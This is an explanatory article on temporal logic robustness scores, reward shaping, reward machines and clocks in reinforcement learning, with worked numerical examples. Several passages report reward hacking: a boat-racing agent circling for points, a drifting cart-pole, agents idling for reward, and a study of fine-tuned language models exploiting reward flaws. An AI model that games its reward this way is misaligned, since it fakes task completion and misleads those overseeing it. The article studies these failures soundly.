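# Temporal Logic Scores, Reward Shaping and Shields in Reinforcement Learning

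## What does a temporal logic specification say, and how does it score a run?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. The agent may be a robot, a simulated car or a program that plays a game. At each time step it observes the state of its environment (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which is often a neural network that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to the end, and a run is the sequence of states and actions in that episode. Papers also call a run a trajectory, trace or rollout.

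Training changes the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect. Later rewards usually count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in three steps is worth 7.29 now. Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes, which assume that the current state and action alone determine the probability of each next state and the size of the reward. This assumption matters a good deal for timed tasks.

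Engineers mostly write the reward by hand, and an agent that maximises it may not do what they intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored 20 percent higher on average than human players without having to finish the race.

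Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* describes a subtler case of a badly specified reward in the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The usual reward is 1 for every step on which the pole leans by at most 12 degrees and the cart stays within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. An agent can earn the full reward while the cart drifts slowly to one side, provided the episode ends before the cart reaches the limit. Stricter limits make training take longer because the agent reaches rewarded states too rarely. Language models also exploit badly specified rewards. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned two models on examples of exploits and then tested them on new types of exploit. Without instructions to look for hacks, GPT-OSS 20B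 exploited about 25 percent of cases and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5 percent.

A temporal logic specification is another way to state the task, using a formula that divides runs into those that count as doing the task and those that don't. The formula has an exact meaning that people can check against the task. It can also express order and deadlines, which are awkward to write as a sum of rewards for single moments. A designer can still get the formula wrong, as with a reward, and an agent can exploit the mistake.

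### Predicates and operators

The smallest piece of a specification is a predicate, a condition on a single state. "The distance to the wall is positive" is a predicate, and so is "x ≥ 3", where x is a robot's position on a line. The logical operators "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) build formulas from predicates. Temporal operators specify when a formula must hold. In Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a logic for real-valued signals such as positions and speeds, each temporal operator can have a time interval [a, b], measured from the time at which the formula is evaluated. The symbols φ and ψ stand for any two formulas.

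- "Always[a,b] φ" (written □ or G) is true at time t if φ is true at every time from t+a to t+b.
- "Eventually[a,b] φ" (◇ or F) is true at time t if φ is true at some time from t+a to t+b.
- "φ until[a,b] ψ" (U) is true at time t if ψ is true at some time t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ is true at every time from t to t′.

These are the Boolean semantics, which make each formula true or false at each time. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. A temporal operator with no interval covers the rest of the run.

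Suppose a robot's positions at four successive steps are 0, 2, 4 and 3, and the specification is "eventually x ≥ 3 and always x ≤ 6". The run satisfies the specification because the robot reaches 4 on the third step and never goes beyond 6. With a deadline, "eventually[0,1] x ≥ 3", the same run violates the formula because the robot has only reached 2 by the end of the first two steps.

Operators can also be nested. To stop the cart from drifting, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wrote a formula that places "eventually" inside "always". It requires that, at all times, the pole leans by less than 2 degrees, the cart is within 0.5 units of the centre, and the cart's speed will eventually be below 0.01. The agent can therefore move the cart when it needs to, which a requirement of low speed at every step would forbid.

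### From true and false to a number

A Boolean verdict doesn't show how close a run came to satisfying or violating the specification. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) compares two oscillating signals under the requirement that whenever the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals satisfy the requirement, but one does so only barely, and a little bounded noise can make it fail. Violations also differ in degree, yet a robot that stops a centimetre short of its goal and one that never leaves its starting point both get the verdict "false".

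Quantitative semantics replace the verdict with a number, the robustness of the run. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and it grows with the margin. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines the score of the predicate f(x) ≥ c as f(x) − c, and the score of f(x) ≤ c as c − f(x). Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, use a slightly more general form, the signed distance from the current value to the edge of the set where the predicate is true. This distance is positive inside the set and negative outside it. The two definitions agree for a position on a line and a predicate such as x ≥ 3.

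The remaining rules compute a formula's score from the scores of its parts. Singh and Saha give the standard semantics, where ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate | signed margin of the state at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) ) |
| φ or ψ | max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) ) |
| always[a,b] φ | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t+a to t+b |
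| eventually[a,b] φ | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | maximum, over all t′ from t+a to t+b, of min( ρ(ψ, t′), m(t′) ), where m(t′) is the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over all t″ from t to t′ |

The robustness of the whole run is the value at time 0. "And" takes the minimum because every part must hold, and "always" does the same because it is an "and" over time steps. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because only one part or one time step needs to hold. In continuous time, infimum and supremum replace minimum and maximum.

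The rule for "φ until ψ" assigns a score to each moment t′ at which ψ might come true. That score is the smaller of the margin of ψ at t′ and the lowest margin of φ up to t′. The run's score is the highest of these scores.

Only the rules for predicates, "not", "and" and "until" are needed, plus a constant formula "true" with a score of +∞. "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ". The infinite score has no effect on the inner minimum, so the result is the maximum of φ's score over time. "Always φ" is "not eventually not φ", and the two negations turn the maximum into a minimum. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) derive the operators this way in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*.

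Here are the numbers for the robot on the line.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position x | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| margin of x ≥ 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| margin of x ≤ 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The score of "eventually x ≥ 3" is the largest number in its row, which is 1. The score of "always x ≤ 6" is the smallest number in its row, which is 2. "And" takes the smaller of the two scores, so the run scores 1. If the robot instead moves through 0, 1, 2 and 2, the margins of x ≥ 3 are −3, −2, −1 and −1, and the largest is −1. The margins of x ≤ 6 are 6, 5, 4 and 4, and the smallest is 4. The run then scores −1, which means it fails the specification by one unit of distance.

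Papers differ on whether "until" includes its endpoint. In the rule above, φ must still be true at the moment t′ when ψ comes true. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, require φ only up to the step before. Take "x ≤ 3 until x ≥ 3.5" and the positions 0, 2, 4, 3. With the endpoint included, no run can satisfy the formula, because no position is both at most 3 and at least 3.5, and this run scores −1. With the endpoint left out, the run satisfies the formula at the third step, because both earlier positions are at most 3, and it scores 0.5. Anyone who takes a formula from one paper and a software tool from another should check which convention each uses.

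### What the sign guarantees, and what the size does not

A run satisfies the formula if its robustness score is above zero and violates it if the score is below zero. This property, called soundness, lets us use the score in place of the verdict. Fainekos and Pappas proved it for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, in both continuous and discrete time.

Donzé and Maler (2010) observe in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that if "true" is written as +1 and "false" as −1, the Boolean semantics consist of minimum, maximum and change of sign. Robustness uses the same rules, and only the values given to the predicates differ. A minimum is positive exactly when all its inputs are, a maximum is positive exactly when at least one is, and a change of sign turns success into failure. So if every predicate's value has the correct sign, the whole formula's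 value does too.

A score of exactly zero does not determine whether a run satisfies the specification. At position 3, for example, the predicates "x ≥ 3" and "x > 3" both have a margin of 0, but only the first is true. Some papers resolve this by convention, such as Kapoor and colleagues, who count zero as satisfaction.

Fainekos and Pappas also proved that the size of the score shows how much disturbance the verdict can withstand. If a run scores r, any run that stays less than |r| away from it at every step gets the same verdict. The robot that scored 1 could have been off by any distance less than 1 at each step and still have done the task. This holds when the predicates are scored by signed distance. For example, x ≥ 3 and 2x ≥ 6 mean the same thing, but scoring the second as 2x − 6 doubles the score without increasing the disturbance the run can tolerate.

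However, the score can understate how safe a run is. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that sits at 0 under the formula "always (p or q)", where p is true between −1 and 2 and q between −2 and 1. The signal would have to move by 2 before the formula failed, but each predicate has a margin of 1, so the formula scores the maximum of the two, which is 1. If a run satisfies a formula made only of "and" and "always" over predicates, the score equals the true distance. "Or", "eventually" and "until" can each make the score smaller than that distance. In general, robustness is only a lower bound on the radius of the largest ball of satisfying runs around the given one, though Singh and Saha describe it intuitively as the radius itself.

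Units matter too, because "and" takes the smaller margin regardless of what each one measures. Kapoor and colleagues asked a cart-pole controller to keep the cart within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees at all times. The best possible score is 0.1, even with the pole perfectly upright, because the position margin cannot exceed that. Whenever the position margin is smaller, improving the angle does not change the score, an effect known as masking or shadowing.

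The score also doesn't measure closeness in time. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must become positive within some interval. One is positive for most of it, another has a single short spike, and a third nearly misses the deadline. All three have the same robustness because they reach the same peak. Similarly, under "eventually[0,2] x ≥ 3" the robot's positions 0, 2, 4, 3 score 1, but if it sets off one step late and moves through 0, 0, 2, 4, the score is −1. You can't tell from the first score that a one-step delay would violate the specification. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift before the verdict changes. The reinforcement learning papers covered here mostly use the spatial score.

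### STL, TLTL and plain LTL

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the oldest of the three logics. Amir Pnueli introduced it into system design in the 1970s as a way to state how programs should behave over time. According to Donzé and Maler, LTL treats time as a sequence of states without durations, builds formulas from propositions that are either true or false, and gives a yes-or-no answer. It can express "eventually the door opens" but not "the door opens within five seconds". Later logics added measured time, and STL added predicates over real numbers, which make a margin possible. LTL can still be scored with the rules of Fainekos and Pappas, who treat it as the special case of a timed logic in which every interval runs from zero to infinity, provided each proposition stands for a region of the state space.

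Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, designed truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) for learning agents in robotics, whose episodes are finite and vary in length. Like STL, it has predicates over real-valued states, which they write as f(s) < c with margin c − f(s), and it uses the same minimum-and-maximum scores. Unlike STL, as they describe it, TLTL does not require a time bound on every operator. Their example is a robot that has to put a beer in the fridge. The exact time it spends on the door matters little, and a badly chosen limit might rule out a policy that the hardware could carry out. TLTL also has the operators "next" and "then". "φ then ψ" is true if ψ comes true at some point and φ was true at least once before it, whereas "φ until ψ" requires φ to stay true until ψ does.

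In practice, TLTL and STL differ less than this suggests. Kapoor and colleagues use a fragment of STL with no time bounds, for example "eventually x > 0.4" for a car that must climb out of a valley. Singh and Saha allow any interval of non-negative numbers as a time bound.

On a finite run, the score for an "eventually always" requirement depends only on the last step counted. Li and colleagues, for example, specify one task for a simulated robot arm as "eventually always" within 0.2 of the goal, and always clear of two obstacles. The score for the goal part is the best, over all starting points, of the worst margin from that point onward. A later starting point leaves fewer steps that could lower the worst margin, so the last step always gives the maximum. The goal part of the score is therefore 0.2 minus the final distance to the goal, whatever the arm did before.

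The obstacle part, by contrast, depends on every step. In general, a robustness score depends on a stretch of a run, so *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) rejects it as a reward for long tasks in a setting where rewards may depend only on the present. The two main ways to use a specification in training are reward shaping and shielding. Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward for partial progress towards satisfying the formula. This makes some tasks easier to learn but, as DeepMind (2020) warns, can change which policy is best unless the shaping is potential-based, meaning that it rewards only changes in a function of the state. Shielding leaves the reward unchanged and places a component between the agent and the environment that checks each action against the specification and blocks or replaces those that would violate it.

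## How is the score turned into a reward?

A robustness score is a single number for a whole run, so it can't directly serve as the per-step reward that most reinforcement learning algorithms use.

The simplest option is to give no reward until the episode ends and then give the run's score as the reward. This makes it hard to work out which actions led to the outcome, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a simulated arm makes 200 moves and the run scores −0.3. Perhaps one move clipped an obstacle and the other 199 were fine, but the score doesn't identify the bad move. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh object that a whole-run score affects every state in the episode equally. An agent can still learn by comparing runs, since harmful moves turn up more often in runs that score badly, but it may need a great many runs.

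A reward is sparse if it arrives only once per episode and dense if it arrives at every step. Even a robustness score given only at the end of an episode is more useful than a success-or-failure signal, because a near miss receives a higher reward than a wide miss. Between 2016 and 2019, three research groups tried different ways of giving the score to a learning agent.

### Q-learning on a window of recent states

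Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm updates the entry:

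Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

A policy can be trained to maximise either its satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a run satisfies the specification Φ, or its expected robustness, which is the average score of its runs. These objectives can favour different policies. A policy that scores 0.1 on every run always satisfies Φ. A policy that scores 2 on 60 percent of runs and −1 on the rest violates Φ in 40 percent of runs, yet its expected robustness is higher, at 0.8. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* uses satisfaction probability as the objective and reports expected robustness only as an extra measure.

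Q-learning can't maximise either objective directly. One obstacle is that the right action can depend on earlier states. If the task is to enter a region and stay there for three steps, the right action depends on how long the agent has already been inside. Aksaray and colleagues therefore restricted the specification to "eventually[0,T] φ" or "always[0,T] φ", where φ covers only a fixed length of time, and replaced each state with a window of the most recent states, just long enough to evaluate φ. If φ is "reach region A within two steps and region B within two steps", the window holds three states. If φ has no temporal operator, one state is enough. Each full window then has a score for φ, and the score of the whole run is the largest of these for "eventually" and the smallest for "always".

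The other obstacle is that a maximum is not a sum. They replaced it with a smooth approximation known as log-sum-exp:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log( exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ) )

The approximation is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β, so a large β makes it accurate. The robot on the line in the previous section had margins of −3, −1, 1 and 0 for x ≥ 3. Their maximum is 1, and the formula gives 1.42 with β = 1 and 1.00 with β = 50. Changing the sign of every xᵢ and of the result gives an approximation of the minimum.

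They then dropped the logarithm and the factor 1/β, on the grounds that a larger sum always has a larger logarithm. That leaves a sum with one term per step, and each term can serve as a reward. If ρ is the score of φ on the current window, the agent receives

- exp(βρ) when the specification is "eventually φ"
- −exp(−βρ) when it is "always φ".

To pursue satisfaction probability, they put 1 in place of ρ if the window satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't.

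Dropping the logarithm is harmless if each policy always produces the same run, but in a stochastic environment it can change which policy is best. For example, in an "eventually" task with eight time steps, one policy might always enter the target region for exactly one step, while another enters on half its runs but stays for five steps. Their satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.5. With β = 50, their expected total rewards are about e⁵⁰ and 2.5e⁵⁰, so Q-learning would prefer the worse policy. A theorem by Aksaray and colleagues would limit the loss in satisfaction probability here to about 0.04, but its proof assumes that maximising the expected sum is equivalent to maximising its expected logarithm, so the guarantee doesn't hold in general.

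Both objectives were tested on small grids where the agent moves in its chosen direction 93 percent of the time. The first task was to reach a corner region within 7 steps. The second was to keep alternating between regions A and B, so that at every time from 0 to 12 the agent would visit each region within the next two steps.

| Task | Objective in training | Runs that satisfied the task | Average robustness |
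|---|---|---|---|
| reach the corner | satisfaction probability | 99.9% | 0.523 |
| reach the corner | expected robustness | 100% | 1.497 |
| alternate between A and B | satisfaction probability | 73.2% | 0.084 |
| alternate between A and B | expected robustness | 93.6% | 0.422 |

On the first task both policies nearly always succeeded, but the one trained for robustness went deep into the corner instead of stopping at its edge. On the second task, training for robustness also produced more successful runs. Aksaray and colleagues explain this by "partial credit". When only satisfaction counts, a window in which the agent almost manages to alternate in time gets the same reward as one in which it doesn't alternate at all, so the agent searches more or less at random until it succeeds. A graded score points it towards better behaviour earlier. Both agents trained for 2,000 episodes, and the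 comparison mainly concerns how fast they learned, because a policy that truly maximised the probability of satisfaction would succeed at least as often as any other.

The window, however, gives the agent more to learn. The second grid has only 16 cells but 676 possible windows of three states, and the number of windows grows exponentially with their length. An automaton can often store the relevant history more compactly, as the next section explains.

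### One score for the whole episode

A table of states doesn't work for a robot arm, whose joint angles vary continuously. Li and colleagues dropped the table and the window, and used the TLTL score of the whole run as the reward at the end of the episode. They believed theirs was the first use of temporal logic in reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions.

Relative entropy policy search runs the current policy several times and gives each run a weight proportional to exp(R/η), where R is the run's score. It then refits the policy to the weighted runs. A limit on how far one update may move the policy determines η. With η = 1, a run that scores 1 gets about seven times the weight of a run that scores −1.

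With per-step rewards, the algorithm can weight each action by the rewards from that time step onward, so an action gets no credit for what happened before it. A TLTL score can't be broken down by time step, so every action in a run gets the same weight. This is an example of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions led to the result.

Li and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated three-joint arm that moves in a plane. In one task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In a harder task, it had to visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles. They compared the TLTL score with two handwritten rewards. For the first task, the discrete reward was 5 near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere, and the continuous reward was a weighted sum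 of the distances to the goal and the obstacles. They searched a grid of weights for the continuous reward and reported the best.

The TLTL score gave the fastest learning and the best final result on both tasks, over four random seeds each. On the first task, a well-tuned continuous reward did about as well. On the second, the TLTL score did much better than the other rewards, and the arm learned nothing useful from the discrete reward because it so rarely received it. The handwritten rewards have an advantage in credit assignment, but using it, through the version of the algorithm that computes new weights at each step, helped only slightly.

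Li and colleagues measured every agent by the TLTL score of its runs, even though one of the agents had been trained to increase that score. They argue that the score has a definite meaning, since any run that scores above zero completes the task, whereas the handwritten rewards depend on arbitrary weights. That is reasonable, but the share of runs scoring above zero would have been a more neutral measure than the average score.

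The third experiment used a real Baxter robot, which had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the arm never to hit the table or the toaster and eventually to reach the slot. The gripper had to stay closed until the arm reached the slot and stay open from then on. Training took 80 updates with 10 attempts per update, for a total of 800 attempts of about six seconds each. Li and colleagues removed the toaster during training and penalised the arm through the score for entering the space the toaster would occupy.

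The policy trained on the TLTL score placed the toast in 10 out of 10 trials. A policy trained on a handwritten reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. That reward was a weighted sum of the distance to the slot, the distance to the toaster and the gripper's position, and the result depended heavily on the weights. Li and colleagues tuned the weights by hand, since an exhaustive search on a physical robot would take too long. They also had to adjust the TLTL score by rescaling the gripper's position, which ran from 0 to 100, to match the other predicates before taking minimums. Scale becomes a larger problem as requirements are added.

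Even so, a single final score remains a weak signal on long tasks. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2020 that earlier methods based on temporal logic rewards scaled poorly and produced highly variable policies, especially when the task had a long horizon or several goals in sequence. Their agent instead learns a neural network model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step it searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted run has the highest robustness, carries out the first action and plans again. This avoids converting the score into a reward, but it requires an accurate model and a new search at every step. *TGPO* (2025) still listed sparse final scores among the main limitations of earlier work on STL.

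### A score for each step from a sliding window

Instead of the final score, the reward could use an online robustness value, which monitoring tools update while the system runs. In *Structured Reward Functions using STL* (2019), Balakrishnan and Deshmukh also reject this option. An online value must approximate "always" and "eventually" because they depend on future states. It can also depend on an arbitrarily long past, and few learning algorithms are suited to such a reward.

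Their compromise is to store recent steps in a buffer. When the buffer is full, they compute a reward for each step in it from that step's own future, up to the end of the buffer, and only then update the policy. Suppose the specification is "always φ" or "eventually φ" without a time limit, and the buffer holds the states from step i to step j. The reward for step t is

rₜ = ρ(φ, xₜ … xⱼ), for every t from i to j,

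the robustness of φ at step t, calculated as if the run ended at step j. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh call these values the bounded horizon nominal robustness, or BHNR.

For the robot that moved through positions 0, 2, 4 and 3, with the specification "always (eventually x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 6)" and a buffer of four steps, the first three steps each earn 1. At each of these steps, the best margin for x ≥ 3 from then on is 1, and the current position's margin below 6 is larger. The last step earns 0 because only the final position, 3, remains, and its margin for x ≥ 3 is 0. Summing the rewards over the steps replaces the outer "always" in the calculation.

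Balakrishnan and Deshmukh first tested BHNR on the drifting cart-pole agent, with the formula from the previous section. Besides limiting the pole's angle and the cart's position, the formula requires at all times that the cart's speed will eventually be below 0.01. With a buffer of 15 steps, "eventually" effectively means "before the buffer ends". A cart that keeps drifting never slows below 0.01, so the agent loses reward long before the cart reaches the edge of the track. For this experiment, they computed scores with sums and products instead of maximums and minimums, which keeps the scores between 0 and 1.

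Two agents learned the task with Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, one with the standard reward and the other with BHNR. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, and from early in training the BHNR agent kept the pole up for longer. This shows that the new reward speeds up learning on an easy problem, but not whether it stops the drift, because the published results cover episode length and total reward but not the cart's speed or final position.

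In the second experiment, a simulated four-propeller drone (a quadrotor) had to fly to a random goal. The specification required the drone, at all times, to come within 5 centimetres of the goal in the next 5 seconds and to rotate at no more than 5 degrees per second. The comparison reward, from an earlier paper by other researchers, was a weighted sum of errors in position, orientation, rotation and speed. Over about a million steps, the BHNR agent learned faster and reached a higher normalised reward.

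This result is harder to interpret. The simulation ran at 200 steps per second and the buffer held 100 steps, so each reward covered at most half a second of a task with a five-second deadline and could not show whether the agent had met it. For the position requirement, the score measured only how close the drone came to the goal within the buffer. That may well be a good training signal, but it is closer to a distance reward than to the formula. Each agent's curve also shows its own rescaled reward, so the two curves measure different things, and there is no figure for how many flights reached the goal in time. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's poster, *Structured Rewarding using STL*, states that the method doesn't guarantee a good policy for systems as complex as a quadrotor.

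### Why adding up margins changes the task

Per-step rewards make credit assignment easier, but a learning algorithm adds them up, and a sum of margins can rank runs differently from the formula. An example uses the formula "eventually x ≥ 3" and two ten-step runs, with rewards summed without discounting.

| Positions | Sum of margins | Robustness | Satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 at every step | −1 | −0.1 | no |
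| 0 for nine steps, then 3.1 | −26.9 | 0.1 | yes |

An agent that maximises the sum will prefer to wait just short of the goal. Summing causes a different problem for "always", because high scores at many steps can outweigh a violation. Under "always x ≤ 6", nine steps at 0 and one at 7 violate the formula but score 53 in total, while ten steps at 5.9 satisfy it and score only 1. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling over time by totalling them separately.

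If "eventually x ≥ 3" is the whole specification, BHNR removes the outer operator and scores x ≥ 3 at each step, which gives exactly the sums in the table. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's own formulas put "eventually" inside "always", which helps if the buffer is long enough. With a buffer of ten steps, every step of the successful run earns the best margin still to come, 0.1, for a total of 1. The run that waits at 2.9 still totals −1, so the successful run now scores higher. With two buffers of five steps, however, the first five steps of the successful run earn −3 each and its total falls to −14.5, so the agent would again do better to wait at 2.9.

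The exponential rewards of Aksaray and colleagues also put the runs in the right order, but they do so because the largest margin dominates the sum. With β = 50, the run that waits at 2.9 earns about 0.07 and the successful one about 148. With β = 1, the totals are about 9.0 and 1.6, so the waiting run earns more. A large β produces very large rewards, which Aksaray and colleagues warn slow down Q-learning. For example, a margin of 1.5 with β = 50 gives a reward of about 4 × 10³². Singh and Saha also generate rewards during the run but change the semantics of STL itself, so their approach belongs with the other alternatives to minimum and maximum.

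Another solution is to pay for changes in the score. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, write tasks as trees that combine STL formulas with operators such as "first this, then that". At each step they compute the robustness Φₜ of the run so far and pay, apart from a scaling factor,

rₜ = γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁

If γ = 1, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, which leaves the final score minus the initial one. The agent can't change the initial score, so a higher total means a higher final score. For the robot at 0, 2, 4 and 3 and the task "eventually x ≥ 3", the scores so far are −3, −1, 1 and 1. The first two moves each raise the score by 2 and the third leaves it unchanged, so the rewards are 2, 2 and 0. They add up to 4, which is 1 − (−3).

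This reward is zero once the score can no longer change. After the agent has violated an "always" requirement, it can't undo the violation, and further violations of the same size bring no penalty. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty for each step that breaks a safety requirement, in proportion to the size of the violation. They also add a term for progress on parallel parts of a task, because a minimum only reflects improvement in the weakest part. The progress term cancels out over the episode, but the safety penalty stays in the total.

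They prove that every policy that maximises this total satisfies the specification if the environment is deterministic, there are finitely many actions, and from almost every starting state some run has a positive final score after penalties. If the environment is stochastic, they prove only a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the specification, and a policy with large margins and occasional failures can again score higher than one that always succeeds narrowly.

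Rewarding changes in the score also makes the reward depend on history. The robot's last move, from 4 to 3, received a reward of 0 because the robot had already been at 4. If it had moved from 2 to 3 without ever having gone further, it would have received a reward of 1 at the same position. An agent that observes only its current position cannot tell these cases apart.

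## How can the agent be given the memory that a timed specification needs?

A robot needs some memory of its run if the reward depends on how much of the task it has already done, and for almost any task with an order or a deadline. A simple case from *TGPO* is "eventually reach region A, and then reach region B". Suppose A is at the right-hand end of a line and B is at the left-hand end. A robot in the middle should go right if it hasn't yet been to A and left if it has. Its position is the same in both cases, so a policy based only on position cannot give the correct direction in both.

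Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume this doesn't happen. Q-learning, for instance, uses the best table entry for the next state as an estimate of all the reward still to come. If that reward also depends on whether the robot has been to A, the entry for "middle, go left" goes up on some runs and down on others. It may settle on an average that fits neither case, or never settle. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* warns that learning can even diverge, particularly with Q-learning and actor-critic methods, which train one network to act and another, the critic, to estimate future reward.

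*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) points out that an agent still needs memory when it is rewarded more often, because intermediate robustness scores also depend on history.

One remedy is to give the agent a window of its past states. Aksaray and colleagues could use a short window only because they restricted the shape of the formula. For a general STL formula, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) state in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* that the window must cover the formula's whole horizon, the longest stretch of time that can affect its truth. Adding up the upper time limits of nested operators gives the horizon, which is 130 steps for "always[0,100] (if x ≥ 3, then eventually[0,30] x ≤ 2)". A formula without time limits may need a window as long as the entire episode.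 In a 500-step cart-pole episode with four numbers per state, the policy would then have 2,000 inputs, most of them irrelevant at any given moment.

### Reward machines

For "A, then B", the agent only needs to remember whether it has been to A. A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a finite-state automaton that stores facts like this. At every step, a detector identifies which events have just occurred, such as "the robot is in A". The machine then moves to its next state and gives the reward attached to that move.

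This task needs three machine states: u₀ before the robot reaches A, u₁ after it reaches A, and u₂ after it goes on to B. The agent observes the machine's state along with its own position, so it can learn to go right in u₀ and left in u₁. Given the machine's state and the robot's position, the reward no longer depends on anything earlier, so standard algorithms work again.

The events can also be STL formulas. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) call this combination RM-STL in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*. The machine has to change state before the run ends, so their software computes an interval that must contain the final robustness score. After the positions 0, 2 and 4, for example, the final score of "eventually x ≥ 3" is at least 1, whatever the robot does next. An event occurs when the lower end of the interval reaches a chosen threshold,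 or when the upper end falls to a chosen threshold.

The first test of RM-STL used a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key and then open a door. The environment's usual reward comes only when the door opens, and is higher the sooner it opens. All agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. On the largest grid, 12 by 12 cells, the average reward over five training runs was 0.979 with RM-STL and 0.197 with plain PPO.

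The second average has a standard deviation of 0.44, which is what one success and four complete failures would give. Plain PPO did just as badly on the smallest grid, 6 by 6, but matched RM-STL on the 7 by 7 grid. The machine's main benefit was therefore reliability. STL contributed little to that reliability, since "the agent has the key" would have worked as an event without a temporal operator.

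Their cart-pole experiment makes more use of time. The cart has to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there, with the pole upright throughout. The agent earns 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents learned to stay on the left after reaching A and collect 2 per step for the rest of the episode. To prevent this, a second machine ends the episode when the following formula becomes true:

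eventually[100,200] always[0,300] x < 0

The formula describes a cart that stays left of centre for 300 steps, starting between step 100 and step 200. All ten training runs with the second machine reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some runs without it remained at about 800.

The designers had to know about this habit before they could write a formula against it. The end of the episode also depends on how long the cart has been on the left, which the second machine's state doesn't record. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues generally prefer events with short horizons, whose current robustness can be added to the agent's observations.

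### Adding clocks

An ordinary reward machine can record that the robot has been to A, but not how long ago, unless it has a separate state for every time step. In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) add clocks, variables that increase with time, to the machine. A move of the machine can require a clock to be within certain limits and can reset it to zero. In one example, a taxi must pick up its passenger while a clock y is at most 14, and it earns more if heavy traffic makes it drive slowly. The agent chooses each action and how long to wait before taking it.

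The agent needs to observe the clocks too, which enlarges the table that Q-learning has to fill. The agent needs to track each clock only up to M, the largest number in any of the machine's conditions, because no condition changes between true and false once the clock passes M. If time moves in whole steps, each clock has M + 2 possible values: 0 to M, and "more than M". The taxi's machine has two clocks and M = 14, so every combination of taxi state and machine state splits into 16² = 256 states. Roy and colleagues show that Q-learning on this larger table converges to the best policy under the usual assumptions, which include trying every action in every state infinitely often.

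However, restricting waits to whole time units can rule out good behaviour. In one small example, an agent that waits 0.1 time units before its first move earns about 11.1 in total. The same moves earn about −3.7 with no wait and −4.1 with a wait of 1. Waits shorter than 0.1 earn even more, but a wait of exactly zero breaks a condition, so there is no best policy.

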